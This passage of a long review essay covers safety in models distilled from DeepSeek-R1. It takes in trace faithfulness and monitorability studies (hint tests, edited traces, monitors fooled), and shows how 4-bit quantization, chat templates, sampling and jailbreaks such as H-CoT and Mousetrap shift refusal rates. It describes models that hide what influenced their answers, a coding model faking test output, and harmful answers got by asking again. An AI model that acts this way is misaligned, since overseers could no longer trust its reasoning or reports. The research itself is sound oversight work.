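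*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students. Most of the teachers were models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the students were chat models with up to 14 billion. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer. Some strong teachers worked poorly with particular students, and the gap remained after further reinforcement learning. Training on traces from the weak 1.5-billion-parameter teacher also lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general tests by 48 to 57 per cent.

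The safety behaviour the students acquired was also inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had first received an unsafe answer received safe ones more than half the time. A test that samples one answer per prompt can therefore misrepresent how a model usually responds to that prompt, and a user who asks again may get a different result.

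The paper traces the unsafe answers to the student's starting model. The student's token probabilities before and after training differed less on unsafe answers than on safe ones, and the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of answer more clearly. The paper interprets this as evidence that old behaviour survives beneath the new reasoning. That may be so, but the training consisted largely of safety reasoning and refusals, so refusals should differ most from the old model's answers even if no particular old behaviour had survived.

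Pathmanathan and Huang generate eight answers with the student model and keep the one whose internal activity least resembles the starting model's. With a fixed choice of layer, this reduced attack success by 28 to 35 per cent, depending on the benchmark, compared with taking a single answer. They describe the loss of utility as minimal, but their figures show that scores fell by 7.6 per cent on school mathematics and 11.4 per cent on general knowledge, and neither test detects over-refusal. The method also adds to the load on local hardware, which has to generate eight answers for every one the user reads and run the starting model to compare them.

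## Do the reasoning traces of distilled models show how they reach their answers?

The reasoning traces of distilled models only partly show how they reach their answers. The models rely heavily on their traces, but a trace can still leave out something that decided the answer. This matters for anyone who hopes to supervise a small model by reading its traces, and for Yong and Bach's account of self-jailbreaking, which assumes that traces influence answers.

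### Influence, faithfulness and monitorability

A trace has influence if changing it would change the answer. For example, if a model multiplies two long numbers by writing out partial products and adding them, altering one of those products will change the total.

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours option B on a chemistry question, and the model switches its answer from C to B for that reason. The trace is faithful if the model writes that it is relying on the professor's view, and unfaithful if it gives a chemistry argument for B instead.

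A trace is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or catch bad behaviour. For example, a coding model might write that it can't fix a bug and will make the program print the expected test result instead. Anyone who reads that line knows to reject the code, even if the rest of the trace is muddled.

None of these properties guarantees the others. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the traces of the 7B and 8B R1 students influenced their answers without being faithful. When a planted suggestion changed a student's answer, the student often reasoned towards the suggested option with growing confidence, without acknowledging the suggestion. By contrast, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, was confident in the suggested option before it wrote anything. Its trace acknowledged the suggestion but barely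 changed that confidence.

A monitor can also succeed when nobody knows whether the traces are faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026; not the SafeSteer team) gave models factual questions with hints attributed to an authority. On a small set of cases, their monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. Seven kinds of analysis of the models' internal activity found no compact mechanism behind the changes, so the faithfulness of the traces remained unverified. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the traces may not have helped the monitor.

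### Cutting and altering the trace

To measure influence, researchers interfere with the trace and see what happens to the answer. One method is to cut the trace off after each step and make the model answer immediately. If the full trace has steps $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and leads to the answer $A$, the researcher records

$$c_i = P(A \mid \text{question}, r_1, \dots, r_i),$$

the probability that the model gives to $A$ after $i$ steps. A flat line suggests that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason, while a rising line suggests that the reasoning contributed.

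Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied this method to three R1 students (7B, 8B and 32B) on five sets of multiple-choice questions, covering common sense, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. On average, the students changed their first answer after reasoning in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for three chat models and 24 per cent for two models trained by reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B.

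The students' traces therefore matter more to their answers, partly because the students started with more uncertainty than the other models. The chat models often ended up about as accurate as the students. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a student's confidence often jumped only near the end of the trace. They take this as a sign that the whole trace was necessary, but a last step that states the answer would produce the same jump.

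In the Microsoft study *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the reasoning traces of the 1.5B, 7B and 8B distilled models with a sentence declaring that the thinking was finished. On 500 mathematics problems, the distilled models' accuracy was about 10 per cent higher with normal reasoning than without it, and R1's was about 5 per cent higher.

The Microsoft team also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes new ones. As the model wrote its answer, the focus of certain attention heads, small components in the middle layers, moved along the trace in step. One of these heads helped explain a mistake by the 1.5B student, which had to simplify $4(3r^3+5r-6)-6(2r^3-r^2+4r)$. The correct result is $6r^2-4r-24$, but the student dropped the $-24$ after writing in its trace that the constant term was 0. At that point, the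 head attended strongly to an earlier statement that the $r^3$ term was zero. The student had apparently confused the two terms.

Strong attention doesn't prove that the model used what it attended to, so Zhang and colleagues also intervened directly. They paired similar questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides, and copied the model's internal activity at one trace token from one run into the other. In the example they show, this shifted the model's preference by up to about half the distance from one answer to the other. The token was the answer stated in the trace's concluding phrase, so the experiment is good evidence that distilled models carry their conclusions over into their answers. It provides much less evidence about whether the earlier steps produced those conclusions.

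Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the earlier steps by inserting false ones. An inserted step might relabel option A as option B. The model passes if it openly corrects the step and keeps its conclusion, or if it adopts the step and changes its conclusion to match. In another test, the team rewrote the trace's conclusion and checked whether the final answer agreed with the rewritten version. Each cell in the table gives the result on graduate-level science questions, then the result on simpler factual ones.

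| Model | Handled the inserted step consistently (per cent) | Answer matched the rewritten conclusion (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.5 / 57.2 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.1 / 49.2 | 43.5 / 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 55.0 / 64.8 | 46.4 / 64.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8 / 68.0 | 40.8 / 81.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9 / 68.2 | 29.9 / 49.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1 / 65.6 | 19.5 / 13.4 |

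The larger students handled inserted steps better than the smaller ones, though even the 32B student failed about 40% of the time on the science questions. Another developer trained the 32B student further with reinforcement learning to produce Skywork-OR1-32B. That training hardly affected how the model handled inserted steps, but its answers became much less likely to match a rewritten conclusion.

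A mismatch is not always a fault. One version of the test declared a new answer without giving a reason, and a sensible model might ignore that. Xiong and colleagues accept that such independence from the trace can improve accuracy, but they are concerned with whether an overseer can rely on the trace. They also found that models keep reasoning after the trace ends, which someone reading only the trace would miss. On the science questions with rewritten conclusions, letting the student write an explanation before its answer changed that answer about half the time for the 7B student and about 30 per cent of the time for the three larger ones.

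*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) used a stricter test that combined coherence with influence. It started the model's trace with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue. To pass, the model had to be coherent with and without the inserted argument, explaining any change of position, and the insertion had to change the position taken in the reasoning or the answer. Across 12 open models, including four distilled from R1, 49.7 per cent of outputs failed. Most failures were lapses in coherence, such as arguing for one answer and then giving another without explanation. They were most common in mathematics and code, the subjects that make up most of DeepSeek's distillation data.

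Han and colleagues found no reliable benefit from model size, but they found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can make traces less faithful even when accuracy doesn't drop. This fits the result for Skywork-OR1-32B. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled models, which may have helped keep their answers dependent on their traces.

Students may also inherit some of this dependence from their teachers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports an experiment in which the 7B R1 student taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After training, the two models were more alike in which sentences of a trace they attended to.

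These results make self-jailbreaking more plausible, since a model that relies on its trace could well be influenced by an excuse it has written there. But the experiments used mathematics problems, exam questions and everyday queries. A direct test would be to delete the excuse from a trace about a harmful request and check whether the model then refuses.

### How the hint test works

Strong influence does not make the students' traces faithful, because a model can need its working and still leave out why the working went one way. The usual test of faithfulness plants a known reason for an answer and checks whether the model acknowledges it:

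1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The raw score $F_{\text{raw}}$ is the number of acknowledgements divided by the number of cases kept. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that randomness and small changes in wording made models switch answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 to 30 per cent for the hints studied. When a model switches by chance, the hint did not influence its answer, so counting its trace as unfaithful makes the score too low.

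Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) correct for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Let $p$ be the share of answers that move to the hinted option, $q$ the share that move to some other option, and $n$ the number of options. The hint can't explain a move to an option it didn't suggest, so those moves give an estimate of chance. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted option, there are $n-2$ places for such moves to land, so about $q/(n-2)$ of answers should reach the hinted option by chance too. The corrected score is

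$$F = \min\left\{\frac{F_{\text{raw}}}{1 - \dfrac{q}{(n-2)\,p}},\; 1\right\}.$$

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions without a hint, then answers them again with a hint that suggests an option it did not choose. With the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 80 move to one of the other two. The traces for 72 of the 200 acknowledge the hint, so the raw score is 36 per cent. Since 80 answers moved to the two other options, about 40 of the 200 probably moved to the hinted option by chance, and the hint probably caused the other 160. The corrected score is $0.36 / 0.8 = 45$ per cent, or 72 out of 160. This assumes that chance moves fall evenly across the options and that no trace acknowledges the hint after a chance move.

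Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged planted hints 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent of the time. Even a model that acknowledged every planted hint could omit other influences from its traces.

### Hint results for open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) is the broadest hint test of open-weight models. It gave 12 reasoning models 498 questions, with six kinds of hint that each pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace depended on the hint. A second method counted a trace as acknowledging the hint if it contained any matching phrase, such as one about what the professor believes. Three other models voted on the remaining traces. The table lists the models by total size.

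| Model | Parameters (billions) | Hint acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 grading (per cent) | Hint acknowledged, second method (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 | 60.9 | 67.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 | 62.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 81.0 | 71.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 56.3 | 66.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 | 84.9 | 94.7 |
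| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 | 75.3 | 96.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 | 73.1 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 39.7 | 37.1 |

Young finds no strong relationship between faithfulness and size, but measures size by active parameters, the number a model uses for any one token. Total parameters determine whether a model fits on a home machine, and by that measure the smaller models are less faithful on average. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the six models with 32 billion or fewer total parameters average 64 per cent faithfulness, and the five with more than 100 billion average 80 per cent. The gap is about as large with the second grading method. A comparison of eleven models from eight developers can't show that size is the cause, but people who run models locally are mostly choosing from the less faithful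 group.

We can learn little about distillation from this study, however, because it includes none of the R1 students and Young does not classify any of the 12 models as distilled. The two OLMo models and Nemotron come closest, since Interconnects describes their families as distilled from other developers' models. Claude Sonnet 4's scores for these three range from 57 to 81 per cent.

The choice of grader affects the totals and the ranking. The overall acknowledgement rate is 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader and 82.6 per cent with the second method. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh with one grader and first with the other, although Young concludes that the models' relative rankings are stable. The larger OLMo model scores 24 points higher than the smaller one with Claude Sonnet 4 and 8 points lower with the second method.

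Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9 per cent as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 and 97.3 per cent by the second method. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not make clear that the professor's opinion had decided their answer. Whether such a trace is faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness, but a reader would at least know that the hint was there.

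The wording of the hints matters too. Young's score for R1 is almost twice the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the hosted model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. Models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules, such as a stolen answer key (79.4 per cent), and least often when told that they had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation (35.5 per cent).

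That last figure may be too low, because Young does not correct for chance. The earlier-conversation hint changed only about 11 per cent of answers. If 2 per cent would have switched to the same option without the hint, the corrected score would be about 43 per cent. Another hint, which reordered the options, changed about 3 per cent of answers, so chance could explain most of those changes.

### What the answer leaves out

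Models acknowledge hints far less often in their final answers than in their traces. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and answers separately for words connected with each hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Someone who read only the answers would have found none of these words in about two thirds of cases.

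The models differed widely in how often they repeated such words in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. R1 usually repeated them in its answer, so they appeared only in the trace in 24 per cent of cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether models distilled from R1 do the same.

The description "know but don't say" is stronger than the method supports. The word lists include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons. An answer may also omit the hint because it is short. Young suspects that the gap is a by-product of training that rewards only the final answer, rather than deliberate deception. Whatever the cause, a program that hides the trace also hides most of the evidence that a hint influenced the answer.

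### Better answers that depend less on the evidence

Distillation can also weaken a student model's use of documents that the user supplies. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a scientific paper and a question about it. They then changed one fact in the paper so that it supported a different answer, and asked again. For example, if the edit changes a dataset's size from 5,000 sentences to 8,000, a model that reads carefully should change its answer. They call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly at first and gives the same answer after the edit.

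The student was a pretrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter chat model from the same family. The bypass rate in the last column covers only questions the model answered correctly before the edit.

| Training | Correct on the original paper (per cent) | Correct on the edited paper (per cent) | Evidence bypass (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
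| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Teacher's traces | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Every kind of training improved accuracy on the original papers and increased evidence bypass. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own responses, had the largest effect on both. Ordinary distillation from the teacher's traces, the method DeepSeek used, had the same effects to a lesser degree. On-policy distillation increased bypass by about 20 percentage points on questions where the untrained student most strongly preferred the original answer without seeing the paper, and by about 5 points where that preference was weakest.

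The student's stated reasons also became less reliable after on-policy distillation. The paper supported 57.0 per cent of the relevant claims in the student's responses, down from 69.8 per cent. When the team deleted the necessary evidence, the student correctly declined to answer 14.4 per cent of the time, down from 22.0 per cent. A clinic that gave such a model an updated patient record might get an answer based on the model's training rather than the record, along with a convincing explanation.

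This doesn't conflict with the finding that R1 students depend on their traces, since a model can follow its own working closely even when that working doesn't draw on the document. The trade-off is also avoidable. Training on pairs of papers that support different answers recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on edited papers. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher the exact passage that mattered, the student improved on every measure. Its accuracy reached 60.6 per cent on the original papers, and its bypass rate fell to 14.8 per cent. However, someone has to mark the passages for this method to work. Responses were limited to 768 tokens, so a student that writes long traces might behave differently.

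### What a reader can catch

Hint tests are artificial, and a model's trace can be useful for monitoring even if the model scores low on one. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without working through the problem, so it can write about something else in its trace. But planning a complicated cyberattack takes a lot of reasoning, and a model that can't do it without a trace has to write the plan where a reader can see it. Scott Emmons and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, draw a similar distinction between reasoning that rationalises an answer and reasoning that computes it. If they are right, the R1 students' dependence on their traces may make them easier to monitor on hard tasks than we would expect from their hint scores.

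But a reader can have all the relevant information and still misjudge it. In their other case study, Li and colleagues had models look for security flaws in code, including two they call DeepSeek-14B and DeepSeek-70B, apparently the models of those sizes distilled from R1. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the 14B model, the jury's label matched the human one 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

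Across the three models tested, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, the 14B model claimed that embedded null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this claim, but the human reviewers saw that it was wrong, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character.

This happened even though there was some evidence that the model's stated reasoning reflected its internal activity. Li and colleagues found a direction in the 14B model's activity that was linked to identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11, so the result was borderline. But the jury was looking for technical mistakes, and a model that openly writes about deceiving its user would presumably be easier to catch.

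Monitorability also varies with the subject of the task. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) covers two reasoning models that pass text through the same layers several times. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, small enough for almost any computer. With four passes, both scored between 99 and 100 per cent for monitorability on tasks about law, knowledge and preferences, but on the safety task the smaller model scored 35 per cent and the larger 32 per cent.

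Automatic warning signs that work on chat models may fail on distilled models. Cochran (2026) tested one in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*. The method stops the model after each reasoning step, samples five quick answers and checks whether they agree more as the reasoning proceeds. On three chat models, final answers were more likely to be correct when agreement grew steadily. The 7B model distilled from R1 showed this pattern in only about one trace in a hundred, too few for the signal to be much use. Cochran cut off the traces at 600 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model and may partly explain why the pattern was so rare.

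Open weights allow a more direct approach. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's written steps with a partial map of its internal computation and treats a mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. Its detector outperformed earlier ones on four datasets. Anyone who has downloaded a distilled model could in principle do this, unlike outsiders studying a closed model. But it takes considerable expertise and computing power, so it is more realistic for researchers than for home users.

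A false statement in a trace can also harm people who believe it, even when the final answer is correct. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical distillation, checks the facts in each step of the same student model's traces before and after training. It notes that people may read or reuse a trace as a medical explanation whether or not it shows how the model reached its answer.

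Researchers have tested few distilled models in these ways. Each of the six R1 students has had at least one test of influence, but most of the tests were on the smaller ones. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted hints for three of the students, but their main results describe how the models' confidence changed, not how often the traces acknowledged the hints. Xu and colleagues trained their own students for the experiment. There is no good estimate of how faithful a typical distilled model's traces are, and no study here compares how often R1 and its students acknowledge hints under the same conditions.

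### Does anyone read the traces at home?

A company that hosts a model can run an automatic monitor over every trace, although the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier systems are becoming harder to monitor. On a local machine, monitoring is up to the user. Nobody seems to have measured how often local users read traces, but there are reasons to doubt that many read them carefully.

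Reasoning traces can be too long to check routinely. In Young's tests, the typical trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think was 3,818 tokens long for a single multiple-choice question. That is nearly 3,000 words, or more than ten minutes of reading. Many chat programs also collapse the trace by default, and an application that passes the model's answers to other software may never show it to anyone.

A user could have a second model read the traces, but the first model may already fill the graphics card's memory. A small monitor may also do worse than the OpenAI jury, which struggled even when given a reference answer. Searching the traces for keywords takes little compute, but it works only if the user knows what to look for. Researchers know this when they have planted a hint themselves, but a clinic or a law firm usually doesn't.

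Reading traces is most practical for a developer testing a student model before release, or for a business that checks a sample of its model's work. Both would also need to read the answers, because a student's answer sometimes differs from the conclusion in its trace, and unsafe material sometimes appears only in the trace or only in the answer. Someone who runs a student to get harmful answers has no reason to monitor it.

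## Do test results hold on a user's own machine?

A safety result describes one set of weights run with one set of settings, and local users often change both. Fine-tuning a model or switching its thinking mode on or off can greatly alter its safety. Storing the weights at 8 bits usually has little effect on the overall rate of harmful answers. Copies at 4 bits range from as safe as the original to much less safe, and so far the only dependable way to find out how safe a particular copy is is to test it.

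### How rounding can change a refusal

Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the model on a phone or laptop is usually a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party with a single command. Each weight in such a copy can take only sixteen values. If those values lie 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of −0.034. Together, billions of these errors shift the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

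Suppose that the first token of a refusal leads the first token of a compliant answer by a margin $m$, and that rounding changes this margin by $\delta$. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token then switches from refusing to complying if

$$m + \delta < 0.$$

This does not change a firm refusal, but it can turn a borderline refusal into compliance or, just as easily, borderline compliance into a refusal. The opening of the response matters most because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

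We can't tell from this account whether rounding makes a model more or less safe on balance. Kaya tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and got a different result for each. In one test, the models received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. In the other test, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts with no part of the reply written for them. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of these, compared with 45.0 per cent for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

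Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among neighbouring weights, or replacing them with random noise, shifted the models in both directions, and the shifts averaged near zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the direction of the estimated effect. Applying only half of the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, though its ability to predict reference text barely changed. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors in a copy and cannot be determined from the number of bits or the usual quality check.

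With the 8-bit copies, the verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but about equally often in each direction, so the overall rates stayed about the same.

### What audits of 4-bit copies have found

Audits disagree, as expected when so much depends on the individual copy. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models and found that 4-bit quantization left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, where attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent.

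In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found much larger losses in some formats. The audit covers six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Formats whose names begin with Q come from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The digit in the name gives the approximate number of bits. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round.

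| Format | Copies tested | Copies that lost 10 or more points of refusals while text quality stayed within 5 points | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

(An AI judge supplied the refusal rates in the last column. The count of copies that lost refusals uses a separate measure, which is why one Q3_K_S copy appears there.)

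The copies in the third column would have passed a check that looked only at writing quality. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8. It is odd for rounding to improve quality, so this copy may also have differed from the original in some other way.

Other tests of the same models gave different results. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, used another 4-bit format, NF4, and found that Llama-3.2-1B's refusals changed by less than half a point. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused direct requests 21 points less often, while Kaya's GPTQ copy became 5 points less compliant with jailbreaks. *UniComp* (2026) reports that GPTQ reduced safety in both models it covers, though quantization otherwise did well. Kaya also cites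 an audit of 66 quantized copies, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), in which no method was consistently the safest. Q4_K_M has the best record among 4-bit formats. It barely changed refusals in Kadadekar's audit and shifted neither of the two models Kaya tried it on, but one of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M copies failed a wider set of safety checks.

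Most of these tests were in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) covers English, Korean and Arabic, and reports that quantization damaged safety more in languages other than English. So a developer of a regional model can't assume that an English audit of a 4-bit format applies to that model.

### When the grader causes the change

Quantization can also alter the way a model phrases its refusals, and a crude grader may mistake that for a change in safety. Abbas and colleagues describe the problem with a formula. Let $r_0$ be the original model's true refusal rate and $r_1$ the quantized model's. On the original's answers, the grader catches a share $s$ of refusals and correctly leaves alone a share $c$ of everything else. On the quantized model's answers, these shares differ by $\Delta s$ and $\Delta c$. The measured change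 in refusals is then

$$(r_1 - r_0)(s + c - 1) + r_1\,\Delta s - (1 - r_1)\,\Delta c.$$

The term containing $r_1 - r_0$ is the real change, shrunk by the grader's mistakes. The rest is zero unless the grader's accuracy differs between the two models. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of requests both before and after quantization, but the grader catches 80 per cent of the original's refusals and only 70 per cent of the quantized copy's. The measured refusal rate would then fall from 72 to 63 per cent, even though the true rate had not changed.

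Real graders make mistakes of this kind. A common keyword method caught only a third of the refusals that human annotators found in a sample that deliberately included known problem cases. One family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the keyword list didn't contain. After correcting the method, Abbas and colleagues measured an average 4.7-point drop in refusals across eight models of under 2 billion parameters. When they calibrated against the human labels, they found a 2.6-point rise in harmful answers.

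An AI judge can also underestimate harm. Kaya's AI judge found a 6.2-point rise in harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B, while human labels showed a rise of 19.4 points (95 per cent interval 6.0 to 33.4). Much of the gap came from replies that reached the 128-token limit just as the model began to comply.

### The R1 students at 4 bits

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, tested two of DeepSeek's distilled models and QwQ-32B on two sets of 50 jailbreaks, H-CoT and Mousetrap. H-CoT gives the model harmful reasoning to continue, and Mousetrap scrambles a request so that the model has to reason to recover it. GPT-4o rated the harm in each response on a six-point scale, with higher scores meaning more harm. The last column gives the share of competition mathematics problems solved.

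| Model and format | H-CoT harm | Mousetrap harm | AIME (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 16-bit | 2.92 | 0.70 | 46.7 |
| with GPTQ | 3.54 | 0.10 | 26.7 |
| with AWQ | 2.68 | 0.20 | 46.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 16-bit | 3.18 | 1.50 | 75.0 |
| with GPTQ | 3.10 | 0.64 | 50.0 |
| with AWQ | 3.10 | 1.40 | 43.3 |
| QwQ-32B, 16-bit | 3.46 | 1.24 | 66.7 |
| with GPTQ | 3.60 | 1.72 | 63.3 |
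| with AWQ | 3.36 | 1.26 | 63.3 |

Both students mostly look safer at 4 bits, but Yang and colleagues found that this was rarely because they refused more often. Instead, their attempts to comply failed. A model that can no longer unscramble a Mousetrap prompt gives a harmless answer, but it may still comply when the same request is written in plain words. This explanation fits the GPTQ copy of the 32B student, which lost a third of its mathematics score, but it doesn't fit every result. The AWQ copy of the 8B student did much better on Mousetrap with no loss in mathematics, and the GPTQ copy became more harmful on H-CoT while getting worse at mathematics. With 50 prompts per test, some of these changes may be noise.

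Users who run long traces may also compress the key-value cache, since it competes with the weights for memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven chat models with the cache stored in fewer bits. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3 per cent. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them. When Yang and colleagues instead discarded most of the cache, the 8B student's H-CoT rating fell below 0.8, but its mathematics score also fell, to 20 per cent.

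### Prompts, templates, sampling and length limits

The same model can behave differently under different settings. For example, a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can tell it to refuse harmful requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested small models without a system prompt because developers can't count on users to add one. Results from tests that include a safety prompt may therefore not hold for home users who run the model without it.

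The chat template also affects test results. Budathoki and colleagues found that leaving it out more than doubled the share of harmful requests that one Gemma student complied with. Most model files include a template, but some models need the program that runs them to supply it. An appendix to *ASCII Attack* (2026) describes one such case, Gemma 4 31B in Ollama, and warns against measuring a template's effect by removing it. Without the template, the model often wrote gibberish. A keyword method counted the gibberish as compliance and put the template's effect at 52.5 points, at least three times what any AI judge found.

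Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts received different verdicts from the judge in different runs. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the verdict changed between seeds for 5 to 12 per cent of prompts, partly because of tiny differences in the processor's arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, the verdict changed for 13 to 24 per cent. Prasad and Pal also found that higher temperatures made individual decisions much less stable but changed average attack success only modestly.

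An average test result can therefore hold on a user's machine even when the answer to a particular request changes. Someone who wants a harmful answer can simply ask again. If a model complies with a request 10 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

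Abbas and colleagues found that a model's answers in LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit format, depend on which other prompts the machine processes at the same time. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57 to 119 per cent as many answers as quantization did. Testers typically run prompts in batches, while a home user sends one at a time, so the user may get different answers from those tested.

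Limits on response length matter especially for reasoning models, which may reach the limit before they answer. In tests by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8 per cent of prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, and 18.3 per cent of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would reduce the figure to 11.7 per cent, but a missing answer isn't a refusal, and a user who allows longer responses might get the missing answers. The cap that Arrieta and colleagues put on the 70B R1 student's responses may have hidden some unsafe answers in the same way. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) suggests that cutting a trace short could also cause unsafe answers, by removing the model's chance to reconsider a harmful request, but this remains a conjecture.

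### Thinking on and off

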